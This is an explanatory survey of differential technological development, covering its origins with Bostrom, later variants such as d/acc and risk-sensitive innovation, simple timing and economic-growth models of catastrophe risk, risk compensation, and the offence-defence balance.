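# Differential technological development: its assumptions, its limits, and the view of catastrophe as a series of mistakes

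## What differential technological development means and where the idea came from

Differential technological development is a strategy in which governments, funders and companies delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. Most supporters assume that a useful technology will eventually arrive whatever anyone does, so they try to reduce risk by changing the order and pace in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in 2002. People now invoke it in debates about synthetic biology and, above all, artificial intelligence (AI), where it became the principle that research on making systems safe should outpace research on making them more capable.

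### Bostrom's proposal

Bostrom coined the term in a paper on existential risks, dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently wreck its future. He described the policy as trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and to speed up beneficial ones, above all any that reduce the hazards of other technologies. *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, by the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), reproduces the whole passage, in which the definition follows from a premise about bans.

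The premise is that nobody can reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. A ban is especially hard to enforce on a technology that needs neither rare materials nor large plants. Imperfect enforcement may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on nanobots, microscopic machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment, could be fatal to everyone. Bostrom concluded that people can still influence how fast each technology develops and perhaps which one comes first.

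Nanotechnology was a leading worry at the time, and Bostrom wanted defensive systems in place before many independent powers had offensive capabilities, because a secret that many share is very hard to contain. In biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to hold back biological weapons and the means of delivering them. He counted advances that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country made them. He also wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, developed early, because it could shorten the gap between the first dangerous nanobots and adequate defences against them. Nielsen doubts that the category of technologies to develop early is clear enough to guide funding, and he suspects that few people would put superintelligence in it today.

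Bostrom later broadened the premise into the technology completion conjecture, that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg compares this conjecture with the history of attempts to ban or restrict technologies. A 1995 United Nations protocol prohibited blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them appears low. Bans on human reproductive cloning have held, apparently because hardly anyone wants it. American export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s largely failed because code is easy to send across borders. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work where the infrastructure is large, costly and visible, where demand is weak, or where a single authority decides and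 enforces. They tend to fail where people can develop the technology cheaply in small facilities and have strong reasons to do so.

None of the bans he examined was completely effective. But the record supports a weaker premise than Bostrom's, that some imperfect bans still cause long delays, and delay is half of Bostrom's rule. Nielsen compares bans to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

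### How the idea widened

Bostrom's rule compares technologies with one another. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, writing about AI in 2012, thought this was too narrow. They argued that a good outcome from an "intelligence explosion", a rapid advance of AI to superintelligence, would also depend on solving problems in decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) and value theory before anyone built a superintelligent system. Those solutions are not technologies in the ordinary sense, so Muehlhauser and Salamon proposed differential intellectual progress, which gives risk-reducing knowledge of any kind priority over risk-increasing knowledge. This principle includes Bostrom's rule as a special case.

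The rule about safety and capability comes from their application of the idea to AI. As quoted in a 2020 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, they wanted progress on the scientific, philosophical and technological problems of AI safety to outpace progress on AI capability, so that people would develop safe superhuman AI before superhuman AI of an arbitrary kind.

Brian Tomasik, another writer on long-term risk, extended the idea by tentatively suggesting that the social sciences and cosmopolitan attitudes be sped up relative to technology as a whole. His suggestion assumes that technology increases risk on average, a judgement that Bostrom's original formula cannot express. Convergence Analysis proposes the name "differential progress" for the broadest version of the idea, which would also include changes that are not mainly intellectual, such as the spread of democracy to a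 country where people are already familiar with it.

The same post distinguishes all these rules from the simple advice to do good. Handing out bed nets against malaria saves children's lives and may be an excellent use of money even if it has no effect on catastrophic risk. Slowing a very slightly risky technology that would greatly improve people's lives counts as differential progress but could still be a bad idea. The rule ranks developments only by their effect on risk, so anyone who applies it has to consider the other harms and benefits separately.

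Bostrom returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he applied it to the timing of advanced AI relative to other technologies, and in a 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis. This is roughly the idea that some future discovery could make civilisation very easy to destroy unless the world governs itself far more tightly than it does now. Sandberg illustrates the worry with nuclear weapons, which happen to require rare substances and expensive refining. If a clever arrangement of household ingredients had been enough to set off a chain reaction, civilisation might well have ended once the recipe became widely known.

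The 2019 paper also restated the definition, which *Differential technology development* (Wen, 2024) quotes in an overview of the field. The new wording singles out dangerous technologies "that raise the level of existential risk" and adds natural risks to those that beneficial technologies should reduce. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord endorsed the strategy in his book *The Precipice*. Much as Bostrom originally had, he argued that even where preventing a risky technology is too difficult, speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones may lower existential risk.

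### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Until 2022 most of this discussion took place within a small community concerned with existential risk. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, tried to bring it into mainstream technology policy. Their precedent was climate change, where governments had deliberately advanced low-emission technologies to limit the harm from older ones. The announcement of the preprint, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, divides protective technologies by the way they reduce risk:

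- A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself. Carbon capture equipment on a fossil-fuel power plant is an example.
- A defensive technology leaves the risky technology as it is and reduces the danger from it. A vaccine against a pathogen that a laboratory has made more transmissible works in this way.
- A substitute technology provides similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

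The boundaries are not always sharp. Sandberg, a co-author of the preprint, classes seat belts and airbags as defensive technology because they leave the basic car unchanged, but a carmaker that builds them in could reasonably say it has modified the car. For AI, methods that change how a system behaves would be safety technologies, while better screening of orders for synthetic DNA would be a defensive technology against someone who used AI to design a pathogen.

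The approach depends on being able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects and to change the relative timing of technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues judge both to be feasible only sometimes, and they offer the approach as one way to generate policy options, which then need wider scrutiny. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps the three protective categories but uses its title as the new name for the approach.

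### Buterin's defensive acceleration

The version best known in the technology industry comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In late 2023 he published "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto of similar title by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology in general but made an exception for superintelligent AI, which he feared could cause disaster or an irreversible loss of human power if people built it the wrong way. He called his alternative "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

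In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) restates the core idea that people should accelerate technology, but favour technologies that improve their ability to defend over those that improve their ability to harm. He also wants them to favour technologies that spread power over those that concentrate it in an elite that decides for everyone. As signs of progress, he lists work on open-source vaccines, growing attention to indoor air quality, and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts.

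Bostrom's rule gave equal weight to delay and acceleration. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a survey of the field, notes that d/acc puts more emphasis on accelerating defence than on slowing offence. A political reason for this preference is that researchers welcome new funding and resist cuts, so Sandberg expects acceleration to be easier to sell. D/acc also differs in its concern with concentrated power. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously because it would make rules easier to enforce, so his test might favour a state surveillance system that Buterin's would reject.

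Buterin still supports some delay. According to ChainCatcher's summary of the 2025 essay, he proposes legal liability for those who use, deploy and develop AI, and a global "soft pause," a mechanism in industrial-scale hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent. With that measure included, d/acc differs from Bostrom's rule mostly in emphasis.

The vocabulary has since spread to AI companies. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, an essay critical of such language, cites OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense, a programme whose stated aim is to advance "defensive acceleration in biology". It also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that future technology might shift the balance in biology towards defence.

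### Four readings of the rule

People who support differential technological development may still want different things. *Safety regulators*, a 2020 forum post, lists the ways earlier writers had used the idea, and four of them are easy to confuse. The first is that protective research should move faster than dangerous research. The second compares the amount of work remaining on each side. The third concerns only the order in which they arrive, with the protection existing before the danger does. The fourth aims to keep the power to harm away from people who want to do harm.

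Some invented numbers show how these come apart. Suppose that a defence needs 100 units of research and the matching weapon needs 40, and that researchers complete 8 units a year on the defence and 4 on the weapon. Judged by rates, the defence is winning by two to one. Yet the weapon arrives after 10 years and the defence after 12.5. The ratio of remaining work even deteriorates along the way, from 100 to 40 at the start (2.5) to 60 to 20 after five years (3). At constant rates, the defence comes first only if

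(rate on defence ÷ rate on weapon) > (work left on defence ÷ work left on weapon),

and here 2 is less than 2.5. Funders could correct this by raising the defence above 10 units a year, or regulators could do it by holding the weapon below 3.2. How much danger the gap of two and a half years adds is a separate calculation. If a single careful government holds the weapon throughout that time, the order of arrival is wrong but the power to harm has stayed away from those who would use it.

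Existing definitions mix these readings. Muehlhauser and Salamon ask that safety research "outpace" capability research so that safe AI comes "before" arbitrary AI. The first condition is about rates and the second is about order. Bostrom's nanotechnology example combines order with distribution, since he wanted defences in place before many powers held the weapon. A laboratory that doubles its safety budget can therefore satisfy the rule on one reading and fail it on another.

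*Safety regulators* recommends a strict form of the order reading, in which people use a new capacity only once they can control its side effects, as insulation and fuses control those of household electricity. The post allows that a dangerous capacity may still be worth having if the control arrives before the harm can occur. On that view, the important date is when the harm becomes possible, which may be well after the invention.

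### Capability, safety and alignment

Applying the rule to AI requires three more terms. Capability is what an AI system can do, such as write working software or plan an experiment. Some writers use the word to mean how useful a system is to its owner, but the two differ because a system may be able to do things that its owner cannot reliably get it to do.

Safety is a low probability that a system causes serious harm in the setting where people use it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past technological disasters, adopts the view from modern safety engineering that one can evaluate safety only in the context of use. It gives the example of car crashes, where an analysis has to include the "second collision", in which the occupants strike the inside of the vehicle. Seat belts do much to reduce that harm. By the same reasoning, an AI model could be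 safe as a drafting aid but unsafe running a chemical plant, and some of the controls that make it safe may lie outside the model.

An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users intend. Early definitions were more demanding. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in 2014 of intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein soon afterwards applied the word to a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Nielsen quotes both. Defining alignment by intent alone makes it easier to see that alignment and safety are different properties. An industrial robot behind a fence is safe without being aligned, although Sandberg points out that such confinement rules out many of the most valuable uses of AI. A system that carries out a poisoner's instructions is aligned with its user but unsafe for everyone else.

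The rule faces two challenges. Safety and capability in AI may lie on a single scale, so that researchers could not advance one ahead of the other. Catastrophe may also come through a series of mistakes of varying severity. If so, the order of inventions could matter less than whether people avoid those mistakes and learn from the less severe ones.

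## Why the order of inventions could change the risk of catastrophe

The case for changing the order of inventions starts from the idea that the same technologies could have arrived in a different order. European ships carried new diseases to the Americas long before Europe had vaccines. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines or antibiotics had to come after long sea voyages, and he argues that the reverse order would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. He also imagines a world that developed space rockets before nuclear weapons, where settlements beyond Earth might have made nuclear war less likely to end humanity.

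A general argument for differential technological development needs five premises:

1. Most dangerous technologies will arrive eventually. The record of bans in the previous section supports this, with exceptions.
2. People can change when a technology arrives. The evidence is in the next section.
3. People can tell in advance which technologies will protect them. The next section covers this too.
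4. People can advance protective technologies without advancing dangerous ones to the same degree. For AI, the evidence is in the sections on judging research, on the claim of a single scale, and on tests of AI models.
5. A protective technology lowers the total risk once it exists. This could fail if people who feel protected take more risks, a possibility examined at the end of this section.

Trying to change the order of inventions makes sense only if governments can't stop a dangerous technology for good but people can change when it arrives. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, relied on both premises in July 2026. Its researchers argued that people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down, and they proposed delaying it to 2040 so that the world would be ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

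### A model of the dangerous gap

Suppose a dangerous technology arrives at time D and adequate protection arrives later, at time P. Between the two dates there is a constant yearly hazard h, which is roughly the chance of catastrophe in any one year. The total risk is then

risk = 1 − exp(−h(P − D)).

The model uses an exponential because each year's danger applies only if the world has survived the years before it. If protection arrives first, the risk in this model is zero.

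The table uses invented numbers, with a hazard of 2% a year. It counts years from today.

| Change | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Gap | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 10 | 18% |
| Protection comes six years earlier | 10 | 14 | 4 | 8% |
| Danger comes six years later | 16 | 20 | 4 | 8% |
| Everything moves twice as fast | 5 | 10 | 5 | 9.5% |
| Everything moves half as fast | 20 | 40 | 20 | 33% |
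| Only the danger moves twice as fast | 5 | 20 | 15 | 26% |

Only the time between the two inventions matters, so delaying the dangerous one by six years has the same effect as speeding up the protective one by six years. The choice between them depends on cost and feasibility.

Doubling the speed of all technological development captures most of the benefit of a better order, and it takes less foresight because nobody has to know which technologies are protective and which are dangerous. Uniform acceleration is therefore a serious alternative to differential development. Its drawback is that the danger arrives after five years instead of ten, so people living then face a hazard that would otherwise have come later.

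In this model, a pause reduces risk only if protective work continues while dangerous work stops. If everyone stops all research for five years before the danger exists, the danger and the protection both arrive five years later, and the risk stays at 18%. If the pause begins after the danger has arrived, it delays only the protection, so the gap between them grows to 15 years and the risk rises to 26%.

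Long delays can also require deep cuts to research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 2026 paper on pacing AI, models capability as depending on research inputs that grow exponentially. Its formula implies that halving the share of those inputs devoted to research delays a given milestone by at most one doubling time. If the inputs double every year, a six-year delay requires cutting the share to a sixty-fourth of its original level or less.

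The timing model makes the optimistic assumption that protection eliminates the hazard at time P. If protection removes only four-fifths of the hazard, 0.4% a year remains, which adds up to a risk of about 33% over the following century. Early but incomplete protection gives people more time, but long-run survival still depends on the hazard continuing to fall.

### Risks of a state and risks of a transition

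The formula applies only to dangers that accumulate with time. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called these "state risks" and distinguished them from "step risks", or transition risks, which come from moving to a new state. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* illustrates the first kind with asteroids. Unless someone builds a way to deflect them, a large asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Because the risk grows while humanity stays exposed, there is a reason to develop a remedy quickly.

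Step risks give no general reason to hurry or to wait, because the danger comes from the change itself and its total usually does not depend on how long the change takes. The Forum's entry suggests AI as perhaps the clearest example. Postponing such a step helps if people use the extra time to prepare, but not if nothing changes in the meantime.

Many real decisions involve both kinds of risk. Suppose superintelligence would end all other existential risks if it went well. Building it now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and ten years of preparation would reduce that to 8%, but humanity would remain exposed to other dangers in the meantime. If those dangers amount to 0.1% a year, waiting lowers the total risk to about 9%. If they amount to 0.5% a year, waiting raises it to about 12.5%. The two options are equally risky at roughly 0.22% a year.

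People who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about speed because they estimate the background danger differently. *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that he considered fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable because he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI. The post also summarises disagreements from Kenzi Amodei, who raised a consideration on the other side, the "Great Filter" hypothesis that some obstacle stops almost all life from becoming a civilisation visible across space. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity and is not AI, the background danger could be much larger than Bostrom assumed.

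### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom's 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, applied this kind of reasoning before he popularised the terms. He worried about assemblers, machines that could build many kinds of structures atom by atom. In one hypothetical case, a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, plans for destructive self-copying machines are already on the internet, and those machines are much easier to make than a reliable defence against them. Bostrom concluded that the only option would be to stop assemblers from spreading until countermeasures were in place, if necessary by using force against countries that refused to cooperate.

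Bostrom hoped an early superintelligence would shorten this dangerous period by speeding up nanotechnology, including defences. It could also advise on policy. It would have its own dangers, but he thought humanity would have to face them at some point anyway. If nanotechnology came first, it would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception Bostrom allowed was that it might be important to reach superintelligence by "uploading", which means copying a human mind into a computer, and nanotechnology would make that much easier.

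Suppose the transition to superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the nanotechnology gap lasts ten years with a 2% risk each year. If nanotechnology comes first, the combined risk is about 26%. If superintelligence comes first and cuts the gap to one year, the combined risk is about 12%. But this comparison assumes that the risk from superintelligence is the same whenever it arrives. If reaching it earlier leaves less time for safety work and raises its risk to about 25%, the advantage disappears.

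Nielsen disputes a different step, arguing that superintelligence simply makes the situation worse if it helps offence more than defence. In the timing model, the outcome also depends on how much defence gains. Suppose the weapon would otherwise take ten years and the defence twenty, leaving a gap of ten years. Superintelligence then makes work on the weapon four times as fast, so it takes 2.5 years. If work on the defence doubles in speed, the defence takes ten years and the gap falls to 7.5, even though the attackers gained more. If defensive work speeds up by only a quarter, the defence takes 16 years, the gap grows to 13.5 years, and the risk rises from 18% to 24%.

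Superintelligence could also raise the hazard within the gap. In a later essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) warns that superintelligence may hasten the day when an ordinary person or small group can cause catastrophic harm. If this raised the hazard to 4% a year, even the shorter gap of 7.5 years would carry a 26% risk.

In the same essay, Nielsen describes a limit to what reordering inventions can achieve. Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Whether something is a recipe for ruin can depend on what already exists. A pathogen is less dangerous to a population with immunity, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield exists before many countries have them. But some recipes might be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. For those,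 time P never comes, and the only protection is to hold back the research that leads to them. Nielsen considers cheap black holes logically possible but implausible, but finds it worryingly plausible that self-copying machines could be easy to make and hard to stop.

In his notes on differential technological development, Nielsen doesn't reject Bostrom's conclusion altogether. He finds it at least plausible that using superintelligence to develop protective technologies may prove essential. They disagree about whether its help would reach defenders in time, which nobody can tell from the order of arrival alone.

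### Economic growth and the demand for safety

The most developed argument for speeding up everything comes from economics. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) first assume that the hazard, or risk of catastrophe per unit of time, depends only on the overall level of technology. The probability of avoiding human-made catastrophe for ever is exp(−X), where X is the sum of the hazard over all future time. Civilisation passes through each level of technology once, so faster progress means less time at the dangerous levels. If the hazard falls towards zero quickly enough to keep X finite, any acceleration improves the odds of survival. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. If it falls towards zero too slowly, X is infinite and catastrophe remains certain after a temporary acceleration, but a permanent one can make survival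 possible.

Stagnation is the worst choice in this model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If the century were repeated enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

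This argument gives no reason to expect that the hazard will fall. Their second model supplies one by letting a planner trade consumption for safety. Technology A sets the most that people could consume, and x is the share of it that they do consume. The rest goes on safety, either as spending or as forgone benefits from banned processes. The hazard δ is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

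Here δ̄ is a constant that sets the general level of danger. The exponent α measures how strongly technology affects the hazard, and β measures the effect of consuming a larger share. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology while consuming everything doubles the hazard. If people instead keep their consumption at its old level, the share x falls by half, which alone would cut the hazard to a quarter. Combined with the doubling from technology, this leaves the hazard at half its former value. The condition β > α guarantees that people can always use progress to increase safety in this way.

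A poor society has urgent uses for its income and consumes all of it, so the hazard rises as technology improves. Once people are richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend on safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the pattern in which pollution first grows and then shrinks as countries become richer. The curve appears even if the planner discounts the future at an ordinary rate.

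Survival has a positive probability only if the hazard falls fast enough, which requires γ to be greater than 1. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. The hazard falls too slowly at γ = 1 for its sum over time to stay finite, and below 1 it settles at a positive level.

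Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with γ = 1.5 and growth of 2% a year, and choose the other values so that today's hazard is 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Suddenly moving all technology ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. By their formula, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes over 170 years to halve.

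The result supports faster growth only if several conditions hold, including that the proceeds can be spent on safety effectively. If β is no greater than α, only shrinking consumption towards zero prevents catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the paper, included a similar exception: averting catastrophe may be impossible if danger grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

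Acceleration must also speed up the sources of safety, not just the sources of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves over time at a pace that technology cannot change. The hazard is the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), the total hazard over all time, X, is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Laws, treaties and public understanding may behave like the safety term. If so, a burst of progress in AI would bring the danger forward without bringing forward much of the protection.

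Transition risks weaken the result further. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the speed of technological change to the hazard equation, raised to a power ζ. If ζ = 1, moving twice as fast doubles the yearly hazard but halves the time, so without any policy the total risk stays the same. If ζ is above 1, moving faster increases the total risk. An optimal planner who has already begun to spend on safety raises this threshold to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. The higher threshold depends on a safety effort that can cover many projects at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases. Protective equipment doesn't meet this condition because every laboratory needs it.

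The weakest assumption, at least for AI, is that a single planner makes the decisions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or overturn their result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the shift towards safety, and that the shift may never happen if the values of transformative AI become fixed before people recognise the danger. Wealth may not help with rivalry either, because fear of conquest can motivate spending on dangerous technology however much people already consume, as a commenter points out in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the race to build human-level AI and finds that the balance between speed and safety depends on market structure, resource constraints and institutions as well as technical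 matters. Competing companies and states don't share one planner's interest in everyone's survival, so growing wealth need not make them more careful.

The abstract of a newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), is more qualified. It concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and more safety. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate can be finite because faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. So growth can be too fast as well as too slow, and AI developers cannot determine from the model alone whether they are above or below the safest rate.

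A well-chosen order of inventions may still be better than speeding up all research equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research. They also say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways in which wealth reduces risk in their model. Their work matters most where people cannot separate protective from dangerous research and can only choose how fast all of it proceeds. In that case, slowing everything down may be a mistake.

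### When protection invites risk

Even a well-chosen order of inventions reduces risk less than expected if people respond to protection by behaving less carefully, which is called risk compensation. The total risk from a technology is the danger of each use multiplied by the amount of use. If a new safeguard halves the chance that an experiment causes a disaster, and laboratories respond by running 50% more experiments, the total risk falls by a quarter instead of a half. If they run more than twice as many experiments as before, the total risk rises.

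Nielsen gives an example from nuclear strategy. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan proposed to shield the United States from long-range missiles. Many analysts claimed that the shield, though it seemed purely defensive, would upset a balance in which each side held back because the other could retaliate. With less to fear from retaliation, the United States would have been more able, and more likely, to strike first. The shield might also have provoked the Soviet Union into surprising or badly planned action. The analysts were predicting the effects of a system that nobody had built, so the example shows how protection could backfire but not how often it does.

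The growth model gives a rough idea of how large risk compensation could be among people who behave rationally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't use the term, but the effect follows from their equations. Suppose an invention halves δ̄, making every technology half as dangerous at the same level of care. While people are still consuming everything and spending nothing on safety, they cannot consume a larger share, so the hazard halves. But they also wait longer before spending on safety.

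Once that spending has begun, they cut it in response to the invention. In the long run, with β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the share of potential output they consume rises by about 32%, and the hazard ends up only 13% lower instead of 50%. The cut in spending therefore cancels roughly three-quarters of the protection. If γ is 1 or less, it eventually cancels all of it, because the long-run hazard no longer depends on δ̄.

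When safety becomes cheaper in this calculation, the planner makes no error in letting people take most of the gain as extra consumption. An AI company could do the same by deploying a more powerful model as soon as a new safeguard made its current model safer. Protection is therefore most likely to lower risk where the people who decide how much danger to accept gain little from accepting more, or where a rule stops them from accepting more.

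## Whether protective technologies can be recognised and their order changed

Changing the order of inventions usefully takes both foresight and influence. A funder with great influence but poor judgement may speed up the wrong technology, and an accurate forecaster will have no effect if nobody listens.

### Five disputed technologies

Nielsen lists five technologies that well-informed people put in opposite categories:

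- A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could strike back. It lets one country devastate another, but its purpose is to dissuade anyone from attacking first.
- A missile shield seems defensive, although critics of Reagan's plan expected it to make a first strike more likely.
- Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with superintelligent AI. They might also let companies or governments influence, or even dominate, the people who use them.
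- Vaccines protect whoever receives them, so a group that withholds one from its enemies can turn a disease into a weapon.
- Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate on a large scale, could limit global warming or cause a disaster of its own.

When Nielsen discusses such examples, people often tell him that the answer is obvious, but they disagree about which answer it is.

A second-strike force is hard to classify. Suppose two rivals keep their missiles in the open. Whoever fires first can destroy the other's missiles and escape retaliation, so in a crisis both have a reason to fire early. If one moves its missiles to submarines that the other cannot find, attacking it becomes suicidal, and it no longer needs to fire early. But the owner can also use the submarines to strike first. Nielsen notes that how much the rival should fear this depends on how easily the owner could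 repurpose the force for a first strike, on its institutions and military doctrine, and on relations between the two countries.

People could agree that the submarines make war less likely but disagree about whether they are protective. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the submarines cut the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 0.2%, but raise the expected deaths in such a war from 50 million to 300 million because more weapons survive to be fired. Expected deaths per year then rise from 500,000 to 600,000. If the larger war would instead kill 200 million, expected deaths per year fall to 400,000. Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely enough to tell the two cases apart.

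Much of the disagreement about geoengineering arises because the word covers several technologies. In 2019 Bostrom warned against forms that would let random individuals drastically alter the Earth's climate on their own. Supporters may be thinking of other forms, such as a programme in which governments jointly release reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Bostrom's warning doesn't apply to such a programme, because no individual could run it, but it has other hazards. Alan Robock, an expert on the effects of these particles, has pointed out that they could disrupt the Indian monsoon and threaten the food supply of a considerable part of humanity. A useful judgement has to specify the method, who controls it and how much warming it would prevent. The remaining dispute is about climate science and politics, and evidence can at least narrow it.

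Even careful judgements about which technologies are protective can go out of date. Bostrom wanted to promote surveillance along with superintelligence, but Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He also observes that in 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI, while the reverse is true today. He wonders how far people classify technologies by whichever danger comes to mind most easily.

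In an older example, refrigerator manufacturers replaced ammonia, which is poisonous, with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Nielsen counts this as a case of the market reducing a risk to consumers. CFCs were a substitute technology in Sandbrink and colleagues' sense, and they made kitchens safer, but they also turned out to damage the ozone layer.

*Beyond Defensive Technology* tries to define defensive technology without reference to anyone's intentions, as technology that makes the status quo harder to change. This covers sprinklers against accidental fires as well as shields against attackers. The value of a defence then depends on what it defends. Research that makes AI models resist "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round their restrictions) hinders criminals who want to misuse the models, but a dictator could use it to stop citizens from tampering with the models that monitor them. The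 post still predicts that most defensive technologies will do more good than harm, because people broadly agree about many of the things they want to preserve.

### Why the balance between attack and defence can change

Many of these disputes concern the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it. Analysts often express it as a ratio of costs. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio can change as both sides invest more, so overcoming a $2 million defence might take more or less than $6 million.

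For example, an attacker can go round a wall that covers half a border, so a wall that covers the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line, the fortifications along part of its eastern frontier, did not extend along the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

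They develop the point with two models. In a model of cyberattacks, a defender's software contains N flaws. The attacker expects to find A of them and the defender D, and the two search independently. The expected number of "zero-days", flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender does not, is

A × (N − D)/N,

as long as neither A nor D exceeds N. The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender has missed.

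In their model of an invasion, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads an army of size D evenly over N points on a front. The attacker concentrates its forces on a few points, up to a limit M beyond which more troops at one point would only get in each other's way. Defenders have the advantage of cover, so breaking through takes more than B times their local strength. At each point attacked in full force, the number of troops that get through is

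M − B × D/N,

or none if the result is negative.

The table applies the formulas to an example from Garfinkel and Dafoe, with 10 flaws in the software, 10 points on the front, M = 1 and B = 2. The two sides make equal effort in every row.

| Effort on each side | Zero-days for the attacker | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
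| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders increase their effort equally, the increases help the attacker at first and the defender later. A small army leaves many weak points, and a small security team misses most of the flaws that attackers happen to find. With enough effort, the defender covers nearly all of these gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

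This result undermines Bostrom's assumption that advances are neutral for security if they help attack and defence equally. For example, an AI tool might double everyone's ability to find flaws. If each side finds 2 flaws out of 10 without the tool, the tool raises the attacker's zero-days from 1.6 to 2.4. If each side finds 5 without it, the tool lowers the attacker's zero-days from 2.5 to zero. Whether the tool is dangerous or protective could therefore change within a few years.

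War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the end of this process, when the defender has discovered every flaw and the attacker has nothing left to exploit. To reach that point, defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. They also have to repair what they find, a step the model leaves out. Highly optimised search tools may find the same flaws whoever uses them, which would help defenders by leaving fewer flaws that only attackers know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the short-term effect of automated searches is ambiguous.

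The pattern also requires defenders to be able to cover most routes of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this may be possible against swarms of drones but is unlikely in missile defence. Attackers can also invent new routes, as the superpowers did during the Cold War when they answered work on missile defence with decoys and missiles carrying several warheads. Engineered pathogens could pose a similar problem, since hundreds of new viruses might require hundreds of vaccines. A general defence such as cleaner indoor air would not have this weakness.

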